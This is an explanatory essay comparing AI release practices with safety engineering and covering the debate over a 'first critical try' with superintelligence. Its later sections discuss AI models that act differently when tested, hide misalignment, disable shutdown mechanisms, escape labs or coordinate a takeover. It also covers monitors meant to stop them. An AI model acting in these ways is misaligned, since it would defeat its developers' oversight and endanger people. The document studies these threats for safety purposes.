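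By late 2026, OpenAI was asking for much more evidence before release. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was strengthening safeguards across all stages of training, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it was preparing a new Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get access. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access, and it conceded that such requirements slow its releases. The company still learns from use, but some of that learning now happens in-house. For example, it tested new safeguards on episodes in which a long-running model had misbehaved during internal use.

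Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Like OpenAI, Anthropic now widens access in steps. The two companies have differed more over who should check their work. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that labs like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and on September 12 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

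OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, and gives each of them access based on what a particular evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes this as progress but considers it well short of what Altman promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, will place six people in the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these terms, outsiders can check much of the evidence themselves, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

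## The safety engineers' case: show it is safe before it runs

Aircraft designers once learned much as web companies do. They built an airplane with the best knowledge they had, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the fault and flew it again. Aviators called this "fly-fix-fly", and *The History of System Safety* notes that it worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, recounts in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) how American missile programs exposed the method's limits.

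The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 and blamed pilots for most of the accidents. It could not blame pilots when its new ballistic missiles exploded. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles exploded in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one case, designers had planned the silo elevator's counterweights for raising a fueled missile but not for lowering it. The drive held until the last five feet of the descent, when the missile fell and exploded, widening the silo from 40 feet to about 100 feet.

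Each engineer on the Atlas missile was responsible for the safety of one part, so many problems with how the parts worked together went unnoticed. Repairs would have cost so much that the government retired the whole system and brought forward its successor, the Minuteman. The Minuteman was the first weapon system whose contract required a formal safety program, and by 1969 the Department of Defense required one for everything it bought.

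Fly-fix-fly prevents an accident from recurring, but it does not prevent the first one. The Department of Defense judged that too costly for missiles and unacceptable for nuclear weapons. Leveson adds that organizations keep forgetting this lesson. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a military satellite in a useless orbit, a loss of more than $1.2 billion. The program's risk analysts had considered only the problems of earlier launches, and they rated the step that failed as low risk because it had never caused trouble.

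### Hazards, constraints and barriers

Leveson cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety while settling a project's concept and requirements. System safety, the discipline that grew out of the missile programs, therefore starts early in a project.

Leveson (2011) illustrates the method in *Engineering a Safer World* with the automatic doors of a train. Engineers first list the hazards. A door might open while the train is moving, close on a passenger, or stay shut when people need to escape. They then turn each hazard into a safety constraint, a rule the design must enforce, such as "doors must remain closed while the train is in motion". Writing the constraints down can reveal conflicts. Doors should open only at a platform, but in a fire they must open anywhere the train has stopped. Resolving that conflict on paper costs much less than modifying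 trains already in service.

Next, they look for ways to enforce the constraints. The best way is to remove the hazard, and the next best is to make it unlikely or limit the damage. Simple physical mechanisms have an advantage. If the circuit for a high-voltage outlet runs through the door that covers it, opening the door cuts the power. A computer doing the same job would need a sensor to detect the open door and a device to cut the power, and either could fail.

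When one barrier is not enough, engineers add others. A nuclear plant releases radiation only if something disturbs the process, the protection system fails, and the physical barriers fail. As with OpenAI's layered safeguards, the combined risk is tiny only if the failures are independent. Leveson warns that replacing physical devices with software invalidates that assumption, a problem that for years slowed the introduction of computers into nuclear plants.

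Reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. At a chemical plant in England, programmers were instructed to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all the controls as they were. A gearbox ran low on oil just after the computer had added a catalyst to the reactor and begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every part had met its specification, but the designers had missed the requirement that the water valve be open whenever the catalyst valve is.

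### A small safety case

A safety case combines this work into an argument that other people can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. A company has to explain why its system is safe enough, whereas older rules required it to show that it had followed a list of design requirements. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

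Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. A hypothetical case for one of the train-door hazards might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | One model of metro train, on one city's lines, with yearly maintenance |
| Objective | A door can open on a moving train in no more than one operating hour in 100 million |
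| Argument | The door motor gets power only through two switches. Each switch closes only when its own speed sensor reads zero, so both sensors must be wrong at once |
| Evidence | In trials, each sensor wrongly read zero in one hour out of 10,000, and 10,000 × 10,000 is 100 million |

An independent reviewer asks what could make both sensors wrong at the same time. Both count wheel turns. On an icy rail, the wheels can lock while the train keeps sliding, and both sensors will then correctly report that the wheels have stopped. If that happens in one hour out of 50,000, the hazard is 2,000 times as likely as the engineers calculated. The engineers replace one sensor with a radar that measures speed over the ground, redo the calculation, and check whether ice affects the radar too.

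The designers' tests were sound, and more tests of the same kind would not have found the problem. It came to light only when someone with no stake in the answer questioned the assumption of independence. NASA tried to secure that kind of review after losing the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. On the investigators' recommendation, it gave technical safety decisions to an authority separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. By that standard, an AI company should not leave the final safety decision to executives who are also responsible for the launch date.

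### Safety culture

Reviewers can do little if nobody tells them about problems or acts on their findings. During a test at another Atlas silo, high oxygen levels pointed to imminent catastrophe, but those in charge continued against the safety engineer's advice, and a fire destroyed the missile. In 1986, NASA launched the shuttle *Challenger* after engineers had warned about how its booster seals behaved in cold weather.

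Safety culture means the shared habits that decide whether an organization puts safety first when doing so takes extra time or money. The term came into use after an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it to help explain the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The plant's operators had disabled safety systems to finish a test. In 1992 the group revised its account and put more weight on the reactor's design and on the failure to tell the operators about its known weaknesses. It also extended its criticism of safety culture from the control room to the designers and regulators.

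The idea of safety culture is older than the term. Jerome Lederer, who headed safety for NASA's crewed flights, wrote in 1968 that system safety includes the "attitudes and motivation of designers and production people" and the interest of top management (quoted in Leveson, 2013, *An Introduction to System Safety*). Culture is hard to measure, and people can easily blame it after an accident. It is most visible when someone raises a concern that would delay a launch.

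### What a clean test record proves

A company might reasonably ask why it needs all this if its product has passed thousands of tests. The answer is a short calculation.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a cutoff of about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

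After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a billion times a day, that means up to 300,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell. To rule out more than one failure a day, testers would need three billion clean tests. For the same reason, a developer of automated cars cannot prove them safe with a few million test miles.

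Even this result assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the failure rate is the same in both. That assumption fails if an attacker searches for inputs that cause failures, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. If a test fails and the developer fixes the fault, the changed system is strictly speaking a new one, and the count restarts at zero.

An aircraft's flight-control software might be required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA calculated that testers running one copy of such software would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed for more than ten copies.

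Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly debugging lowers a program's failure rate. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. That helps only if the versions fail independently, and they found neither experiments nor arguments strong enough to justify that assumption at such high reliability.

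In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether engineers could show that software met an ultrahigh dependability target by combining tests, debugging records, models of the system's structure and evidence of good practice. They found that the combination supports stronger claims than any one source, but still falls short of the target. They concluded that complex software might be that reliable, but that nobody had a way to show it.

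This is a problem for safety engineers as well as for startups. Airliners run software that no test has shown to be as reliable as required. The industry relies partly on careful development, but the US National Academies warn that even an organization with the best process can produce seriously flawed software. The engineers' best response is to design systems that depend less on software. For example, a mechanical lock that stops a door from opening protects passengers whatever the software does.

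AI developers can run millions of tests in parallel, which gives them an advantage over the makers of flight computers. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing could work for some slow systems, but noted that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. This is a serious problem for a model that writes software or gives medical advice. Three billion test conversations are practical only if another program judges them, and the testers then need to know how often that program is wrong.

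### Safety cases for AI

Buhl and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers write a safety case before each major decision, such as a release. By then, four companies had published general policies for managing the risks of their models. In a safety case, a company would have to justify its policy for a particular model, for example by explaining why a model that stays below the company's danger thresholds is safe enough.

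To show what this might involve, they sketched a case for a model available to anyone with a free account. They defined unacceptable risk as at least a one in 10 million chance per year that the model would cause an event killing 1,000 or more people. No set of tests could confirm such a figure directly, so they argued instead that the model would be unable to cause a catastrophe. Experts would decide which skills it would need to do so, and testers would show that it lacked them. The case allowed for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer would need a new case.

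This argument stops working once a model has the dangerous skills. The developer must then show that its safeguards will work or that the model will not use those skills to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to show either one reliably. They also reported that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners consider them effective.

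Feakins and colleagues, two safety researchers and a lawyer at the University of York, think that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method's substance. They mainly object that much of the AI literature treats a safety case as something to write when a finished model is ready for release, on the grounds that testers could not make it do anything terrible. Aerospace engineers also test, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An equivalent safety case for AI would cover decisions such as leaving material on weapons out of the training data, or choosing an architecture whose reasoning people can read.

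They found faults in the arguments too. One template used only test results to support the claim that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results were enough. In the train example, that would be like submitting the sensor trials without the wiring diagram. Feakins and colleagues also disagree with other researchers' suggestion that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for less capable systems. They think these arguments matter more for powerful, opaque systems, because the safety of those systems depends more on the people running them.

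Other safety engineers believe the gap starts with the two fields' different definitions of safety. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, has argued that AI researchers confuse alignment, which is whether a model does what its designers intend, with safety, which is whether a system harms people in a particular setting. Roel Dobbe, who applied Leveson's lessons to AI in a 2022 paper, traces harm to how the model, its users, the organizations around them and the rules they work under interact. On this view, a model can do what its designers intend and still make a hospital more dangerous, and an unreliable model can be harmless if it controls nothing.

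Alignment researchers reasonably reply that a capable AI agent, unlike a train door, might look for a way around its safeguards. Safety engineers usually plan for accidents and leave intelligent opponents to security engineers, and Feakins and colleagues criticize a proposal for a "national security safety case" partly because the two fields have traditionally been separate. That separation seems hard to defend for an agent that can search for weaknesses in its own safeguards.

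### No complete specification

Butler and Finelli wrote that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. A language model has no such specification. Its developers can state what they want in general terms, but they cannot list the right response to every request, so they cannot define every failure that a test should detect.

Engineers answer that safety requires a list of unacceptable outcomes and a way to prevent each one, not a complete description of correct behavior. A company can stop a coding agent from reaching the internet or changing the software that monitors it without predicting everything the agent might write. These constraints also limit the damage from unforeseen failures, because they work regardless of why the agent acts.

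This answer is strongest when a model has limited access to the world, and weaker for a chatbot whose millions of users can use its advice anywhere. "Do not help anyone build a weapon" is a reasonable constraint, but no switch enforces it, so the company has to rely on a model's judgment or on a filter that is itself a model. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods may not transfer to systems like these.

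They also struggle to decide how much risk to accept. British regulators ask companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this rule could help with a model that has a tiny chance of causing human extinction. But they point out that the severity of extinction appears to be infinite, in which case no cost would be disproportionate. The rule can set a limit only if someone first puts a finite value on the loss.

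### Paper safety

A safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but the people who wrote it had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than thirty years. Feakins and colleagues borrow the term "paper safety" from his review to describe documents that merely confirm what everybody already believes.

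Official approval can have the same effect. After a DC-10 airliner crashed near Paris because its baggage door failed, an interviewer asked the head of the US aviation regulator how he could still consider the door safe. According to an account Leveson quotes, he replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

Leveson herself is among the critics who say safety cases can create false assurance. People whose job is to argue that a product is safe tend to notice the evidence in its favor. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has raised a similar objection to safety cases for AI and wants companies to publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is built from a hazard log that engineers keep from the start of a project, and that engineers must revise the case until the system is retired.

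That would help only if the hazard log is kept honestly. Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of reassurance, and some AI researchers have proposed that reviewers read both a safety case and a risk case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But the ministry was buying aircraft from contractors, while an AI company often judges a product it also sells, so paying someone to argue that the product is unsafe seems worth trying.

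### What aviation learned from crashes

Defenders of early release can point out that commercial aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes. Leveson agrees, and writes that this approach, called fly-fix-fly, still works well for airliners and nuclear reactors because their basic designs change very slowly, so the lesson of one accident applies to machines that will be in use for decades. But when manufacturers introduced computerized controls and cockpit displays, accident rates on those aircraft rose, and pilots made new kinds of mistakes.

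Frontier AI resembles the missile programs more than the airlines in that its designs are new and change within months. If so, aviation's record supports releasing small changes to familiar systems, but gives little support for releasing a much more capable model.

Wildavsky's warning about preparing for the wrong dangers still applies, and the missed hazard on the Nimrod shows that experts can overlook a danger even in an old aircraft. But system safety does not demand the trial without error that he feared. Leveson writes that "nothing is absolutely safe", and treats safety as a limit on the design that engineers must weigh against cost, performance and time. Engineers also do not have to foresee every chain of events. The Atlas designers needed to ask whether their elevator could lower a fueled missile as well as raise one, but they did not need to imagine exactly how it would fail.

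## The argument that there is only one chance

The US missile program recovered from the failure of the Atlas, but Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody would recover from the failure of a sufficiently powerful AI.

Yudkowsky made this case in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. The third item concerned the "first critical try", the first time that a failure to align an AI system would leave no chance to try again. He thought that most of the danger came from this, and wrote that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out one enormously useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he doubted that developers were on course to achieve even that.

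Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, returned to the subject with examples from engineering and war (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Together the two texts make this argument:

1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI could kill everyone, or otherwise stop people from correcting it.
2. Developers can therefore afford failed experiments only below that level.
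3. Conditions change when an AI crosses the level, so a method that worked below it may fail above it.
4. Therefore the method must work the first time anyone relies on it above that level.

The conclusion would be fairly harmless if experiments on weak systems reliably predicted how strong ones behave. Yudkowsky doubts that they do, mainly because an AI can reason about its own situation. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief waits until stealing is worthwhile. Similarly, an AI that reasons well during a laboratory experiment will conclude that it cannot overpower its developers, so its good behavior there is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on gradual progress, but even a small step can take an AI from being unable to overpower its developers to being able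 to.

Yudkowsky also expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI deliberately appearing more aligned than it is. If that problem arises at a typical point, about half of all alignment problems will first appear after it, in systems that may already be hiding their faults. He offered this as a guess.

Yudkowsky complains that AI developers resemble alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not say in advance what a new one would do. A space agency starts from an idea that should work according to known physics, then spends its effort on preventing surprises. If someone asked its engineers for a contagious virus that stops people from aging, their procedures would not help, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is even further out of reach, and that a wise engineer would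 refuse the job. He denies saying that experiments are useless or that developers must prove an AI safe by mathematics, as many readers thought he meant, and adds that mathematics cannot supply such a proof.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers on Earth could correct its software by radio. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander's battery was wearing out, and engineers sent an update to limit how far it discharged. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a clever repair system does not make a distant machine accessible, because if that system fails, the machine is out of reach again. AI developers depend on a similar mechanism when they plan to retrain or switch off a faulty model, and a capable AI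 might disable it on purpose.

Some readers replied that tests on a replica should have caught the mistake. If so, Viking 1 is an example of an irreversible error, but not of an unforeseeable one.

Mars Observer is a better example of the limits of testing. NASA launched the $813 million probe in 1992 and lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can put a probe in a vacuum chamber and shake it as hard as a launch would, but they can't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but they still missed what those conditions would do to one valve.

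Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. France had learned from the First World War, in which the fortifications would have worked very well, but the next war was different. France left a gap at the Ardennes forest, where commanders expected the terrain to delay an attack for at least three days, and probably a week, while they moved troops into position. In May 1940 the German army came through the forest faster than that, and France fell.

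Several readers corrected this history. One cited the historian Bret Devereaux to explain that the Maginot Line was meant to channel a German attack through the Low Countries, where the French army could meet it head-on. Another added that French planners wanted one decisive battle instead of years in the trenches, and that they got that battle because of the line, but their field army lost it. Yudkowsky answered that war games had exposed the danger in the Ardennes, that the high command had ignored it, and that this was enough to lose the war.

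The correction weakens the claim that the forts were built for the wrong war, though France still could not repeat a lost campaign. Someone had also found the flaw in time, through the war games, but the people in charge did not act on it. One commenter described a similar history at Chernobyl, where at least two people had calculated in classified reports how the reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did. In these cases, better use of existing knowledge might have been enough.

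All of Yudkowsky's examples are failures, so they cannot show how often first attempts fail. According to a former aerospace engineer in the discussion, until about 2009 roughly half of all cubesats (small satellites made from off-the-shelf parts) either never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The share later fell to about one in five, which the engineer attributed partly to companies launching many copies of one design and to builders buying parts that had already flown. The early failure rate supports Yudkowsky's view that new designs often fail even when the physics is well understood. The later decline shows why it matters how much of a "first" attempt is new.

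Failures are less informative when the engineers were willing to risk them. In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket exploded on a test flight, and Yudkowsky used it to illustrate how rarely people get such things right the first time. Critics pointed out that SpaceX had accepted a substantial chance of an explosion because nobody was on board. One of them asked how much more it would have cost to develop the rocket without any failures. An extra 10% would be manageable, while ten times the cost would create a hard political problem. The explosion cannot show which figure is closer, because SpaceX was willing to risk it.

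### Problems that stay hidden

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described, also in 2022, how iteration can fail without any sudden catastrophe. Engineers improve a design by trying it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that, so the process breaks down if they miss the problem. In one of his cases, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion power generator. The design works, but it is also easy to turn into a bomb, which nobody thought to ask about.

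Wentworth saw a similar problem in training models on human approval. People reward answers that look good to them, so training removes the faults they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Further rounds can make the remaining faults harder to find. A developer can search for hidden faults, for example by paying outsiders to help, but this works only if the searchers have some idea what to look for.

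A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared gradual AI development to testing nuclear bombs of increasing size. If a physicist fears that a bomb of a certain size would set the atmosphere on fire, testing one a tenth of that size, then one a fifth of that size, would not make the full-sized test any safer. The small tests would help only if a theory connected their results to the danger, perhaps by relating the size of a bomb to the temperature it produces. Likewise, anyone who expects gradual progress to make AI safer should be able to explain how an early system reveals the faults of a later one.

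### Many chances of ruin

Surviving the first critical try would not end the danger if developers went on to build a still more powerful AI. As with a series of tests, the chances of surviving each try multiply. At an independent 1% risk of ruin per try, the chance of surviving 50 tries is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the example of two tries that each have a one-third chance of failure. The chance of surviving both is 4/9, or 44%.

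Another commenter observed that if the tries never stop, the risk of the *n*th try must shrink faster than 1/*n* for people to have any chance of surviving them all. If the *n*th try has a risk of 1%/*n*, the sum of the risks grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. If the first try has a risk of 1% and each later try is half as risky as the one before, the sum never exceeds 2%. The mathematics is correct, but the distinction matters less in practice than it seems, because even at a risk of 1%/*n* the chance of surviving a million tries is about 87%.

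Assuming that the tries are independent can make the outlook too bleak. If the 1% is the chance that a safety method is completely unsound, and an unsound method would fail on the first try, then the chance of surviving all 50 tries is 99%, because the first success shows that the method works. But if the method has a flaw that matters only once a system reaches a certain capability, earlier successes will not reveal it. Past success is more reassuring the more closely the next try resembles the previous ones.

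### What weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, accepts that there will be a critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often slides from "you have to get alignment right" on that try to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment beforehand. Christiano thinks researchers can learn a great deal from experiments. They can build small models of alignment failures and try to meet still-unmet standards for understanding a model's internal workings.

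He also doubts that developers will face a single large jump from weak systems to strong ones. They can continue to train a system for alignment as its intelligence gradually increases. He argues that systems that hide their abilities while waiting for an opportunity should also be rare, because training favors systems that do impressive things. And he expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to greatly speed up alignment work too.

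Christiano disputes Yudkowsky's argument about problems that appear late. He argues that researchers can study deception in weaker systems. If they fail to solve it, everyone will be dead before the later problems matter. If they succeed, they can go on to study those problems. This is a good reply to the idea that late problems multiply the risk, but it assumes that a solution found in weaker systems will still work in stronger ones.

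Christiano acknowledged that he stated most of his disagreements without argument, and he made large concessions. He wrote that no current plan for aligning AI was very likely to work without a lot of iteration. He also expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it before it was too late. In most fields, people eventually have to admit that a design doesn't work. An AI company, however, could sell a profitable model for years while its researchers still disagreed about whether their methods would work on a much stronger one.

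Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, had complained that Yudkowsky's phrase "first critical try" downplays trial and error on less dangerous systems. In a 2026 comment on the new essay, he restated his view that each level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AIs can change that chance substantially. This work includes researching alignment and ways to control misaligned systems, strengthening society's defenses, and getting the weaker AIs to do useful research. How much it helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks expects only a limited number of dangerous rounds, after which either a catastrophe occurs or people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest.

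Defenders of Yudkowsky replied that he had never denied that experiments teach something, and that what matters is whether they teach enough. One of them compared this to a painter asking whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Telling the painter that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question. This is fair, but it applies to both sides, because showing that past learning might not be enough doesn't show that it won't be. Ryan Greenblatt, who has also criticized safety cases for AI, made this objection in the discussion, and Marks agreed that Yudkowsky's essay did not settle how much experiments teach.

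Kokotajlo, who expects several critical tries, distinguished "first" from "critical". A try is critical if its failure would be unacceptable. It is first to the extent that it differs from earlier tries in ways that matter. If ten identical space capsules have carried astronauts safely to a space station, the eleventh flight is critical for its crew but hardly a first. By contrast, a new AI may have been trained differently from the last one. It may also recognize that it is now running a company's research and is no longer being tested. Once many copies are working together and exchanging ideas, it may even revise its goals.

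Developers could make a critical try less novel by testing the AI in conditions it cannot tell from real use, and less critical by adding monitors and other barriers that would stop a misaligned AI before it did irreversible harm. Kokotajlo thought a single critical try might succeed two times out of three if ordinary overoptimism were the only problem. But he put the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep racing each other, partly because none of them would stop for a year to test. His estimate of the overall chance of disaster was lower, because he thought governments might agree on rules that slow the race. He gave these figures as judgments and said he had no good quantitative way to derive them.

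### Who could take over, and when

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has asked whether a single critical moment has to occur. He points out that almost any action can be a critical try. If a bottle of water contains a deadly poison, someone who drinks from it will not get to learn from the mistake, but poison is too unlikely to be cause for alarm. The Moon landing shows that people can also succeed at a difficult task the first time, after practicing in similar conditions with less at stake. Carlsmith treats the claim that AI developers cannot practice this way as a separate one that needs its own defense.

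To locate the critical moment, he uses the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which here means a position from which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Kind of advantage | What would lead to disaster | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI |
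| Coordinated | Several AIs agree to take over together | Rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
| Correlated, over a short period | Many AIs seek power at about the same time without a plan | Hard to prevent, because the AIs do not need to communicate |
| Correlated, over a long period | Many AIs seek power one after another | Notice each attempt and regain control before the next |

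Yudkowsky's argument best fits a scenario in which one AI gains a unilateral advantage, meaning that it becomes able to defeat everyone else. From then on, people's survival depends on its goals. Carlsmith thinks that developers should try to keep any AI from reaching that position, and that they might succeed if power stays widely distributed.

That could create a different problem. People may need superhuman AIs to defend against a superhuman hacker, or to check work that no human understands. Perhaps no single AI could then take over, but all of them together could. The first time they could coordinate and win would be another critical try. Carlsmith thinks blocking unmonitored communication between them may work for systems somewhat above human ability, but expects it to be difficult with much more intelligent ones.

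When an advantage builds up over a long period, there is no single decisive moment. One AI might escape from a laboratory and spread through data centers in one country, and another might do the same elsewhere six months later without any contact with the first. People would have those six months to regain control and learn from the first escape. If the escapes were only a few days apart, people might not recover in time. A war or a natural disaster could also prompt many AIs to seek power at once, because each would see a better chance of success.

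The label "only one chance" is therefore misleading for some of these futures, but that is only partly reassuring. Carlsmith warns that developers might not recognize a critical moment when it arrives, and that more could follow. A slow series of escapes gives people time to correct their mistakes, but they must notice the escapes and be willing to act.

### Wars are often won

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that both sides in every war get only one chance, and one of them often wins. The German plan in 1940 also had to work the first time, and it did. So a task can be irreversible without being especially difficult. An army can make serious mistakes and still win if its enemy makes more of them, but a single bad valve can be enough to lose a space probe.

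This objection succeeds against any argument that infers near-certain failure from irreversibility alone. The reader who raised it still agreed with Yudkowsky about AI, because the difficulty also depends on how hard the task itself is and how much conditions change between the safe tests and the real attempt.

If the comparison with war holds, an AI that tried to seize power might also have only one chance. That might help the weaker side, because chance matters more in one game than in a series. A player who wins 60% of single games wins about 68% of best-of-five matches. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a superintelligence would face no more risk than an adult playing chess against a baby. Others replied that the first AI to attempt a takeover might be much less capable than that, and would have no experience of how people respond.

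The number of attempts also depends on whether people notice the AI's failures. An AI that fails unnoticed can try something else, whereas people can lose only once. If people detect an attempt, they can study it and strengthen their defenses. One participant hoped that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, would catch some critical failures early enough to make them ordinary ones. Another replied that the company would then carry on for fear of being overtaken, and a later failure would destroy it.

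### How much learning carries over

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Marks agree that some failures would be final and that researchers can learn something from experiments with weaker systems. They disagree about how much of what researchers learn will still hold once AIs are powerful enough to defeat humanity. Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement.

Before training each new model, a lab's safety researchers could write down which faults they expect and which existing remedies they think will still work. Accurate forecasts over many generations, including some large jumps in ability, would support Christiano and Marks. Repeated surprises, especially after the largest jumps, would support Yudkowsky. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether lab researchers believe they learn a great deal from one model to the next, but written forecasts would be better evidence than the researchers'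 impressions.

Researchers can also train a weak model to deceive them, develop a way to detect the deception, and then try the method on a stronger model that has learned to deceive by itself. If the method fails there, the artificial case was a poor guide. A related experiment would compare how a model behaves when it believes it is being watched with how it behaves when it believes it is not. If a remedy removed the difference in one generation of models and still worked in the next, researchers would have more reason to trust laboratory results.

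All of this evidence would still come from systems that could not defeat their developers. Ten successful steps are weak evidence about the eleventh if that is the first at which the AI has a real chance of winning. To extrapolate to that step, researchers would need a theory of why their methods work, and the theory could be wrong. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo. According to Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. The unexpected fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but the designers survived to correct their theory.

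## Laboratories that promised safety first: no product, or products to pay for research

An AI company that fears a failure it could never correct might stay out of the market until it trusts its theory of safety, or it might sell models to pay for the experiments needed for such a theory. Former OpenAI employees have founded a company on each plan. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) set out to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, while Anthropic sells its Claude models to thousands of businesses.

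### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after joining what Hetzner (2024) calls a failed mutiny against Sam Altman. A month later he announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple.

In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to sell nothing sooner because, it says, product cycles would distract the staff and short-term commercial pressure could interfere with safety and security. This removes one reason to hurry, but SSI still plans to advance its systems' capabilities as fast as possible while "making sure our safety always remains ahead". The statement doesn't explain how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead, or who outside the company would check.

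Investors were willing to fund this. The forecast publisher FutureSearch dates the first round to September 2024, when SSI raised $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. In 2025 the company raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The wiki article *Safe Superintelligence* puts the staff at about 20 in March 2025, so the valuation was roughly $1.6 billion per employee. Although SSI stayed out of the market, its competitor Meta still tried to buy it in the first half of 2025. Sutskever refused, but Gross left for Meta in July.

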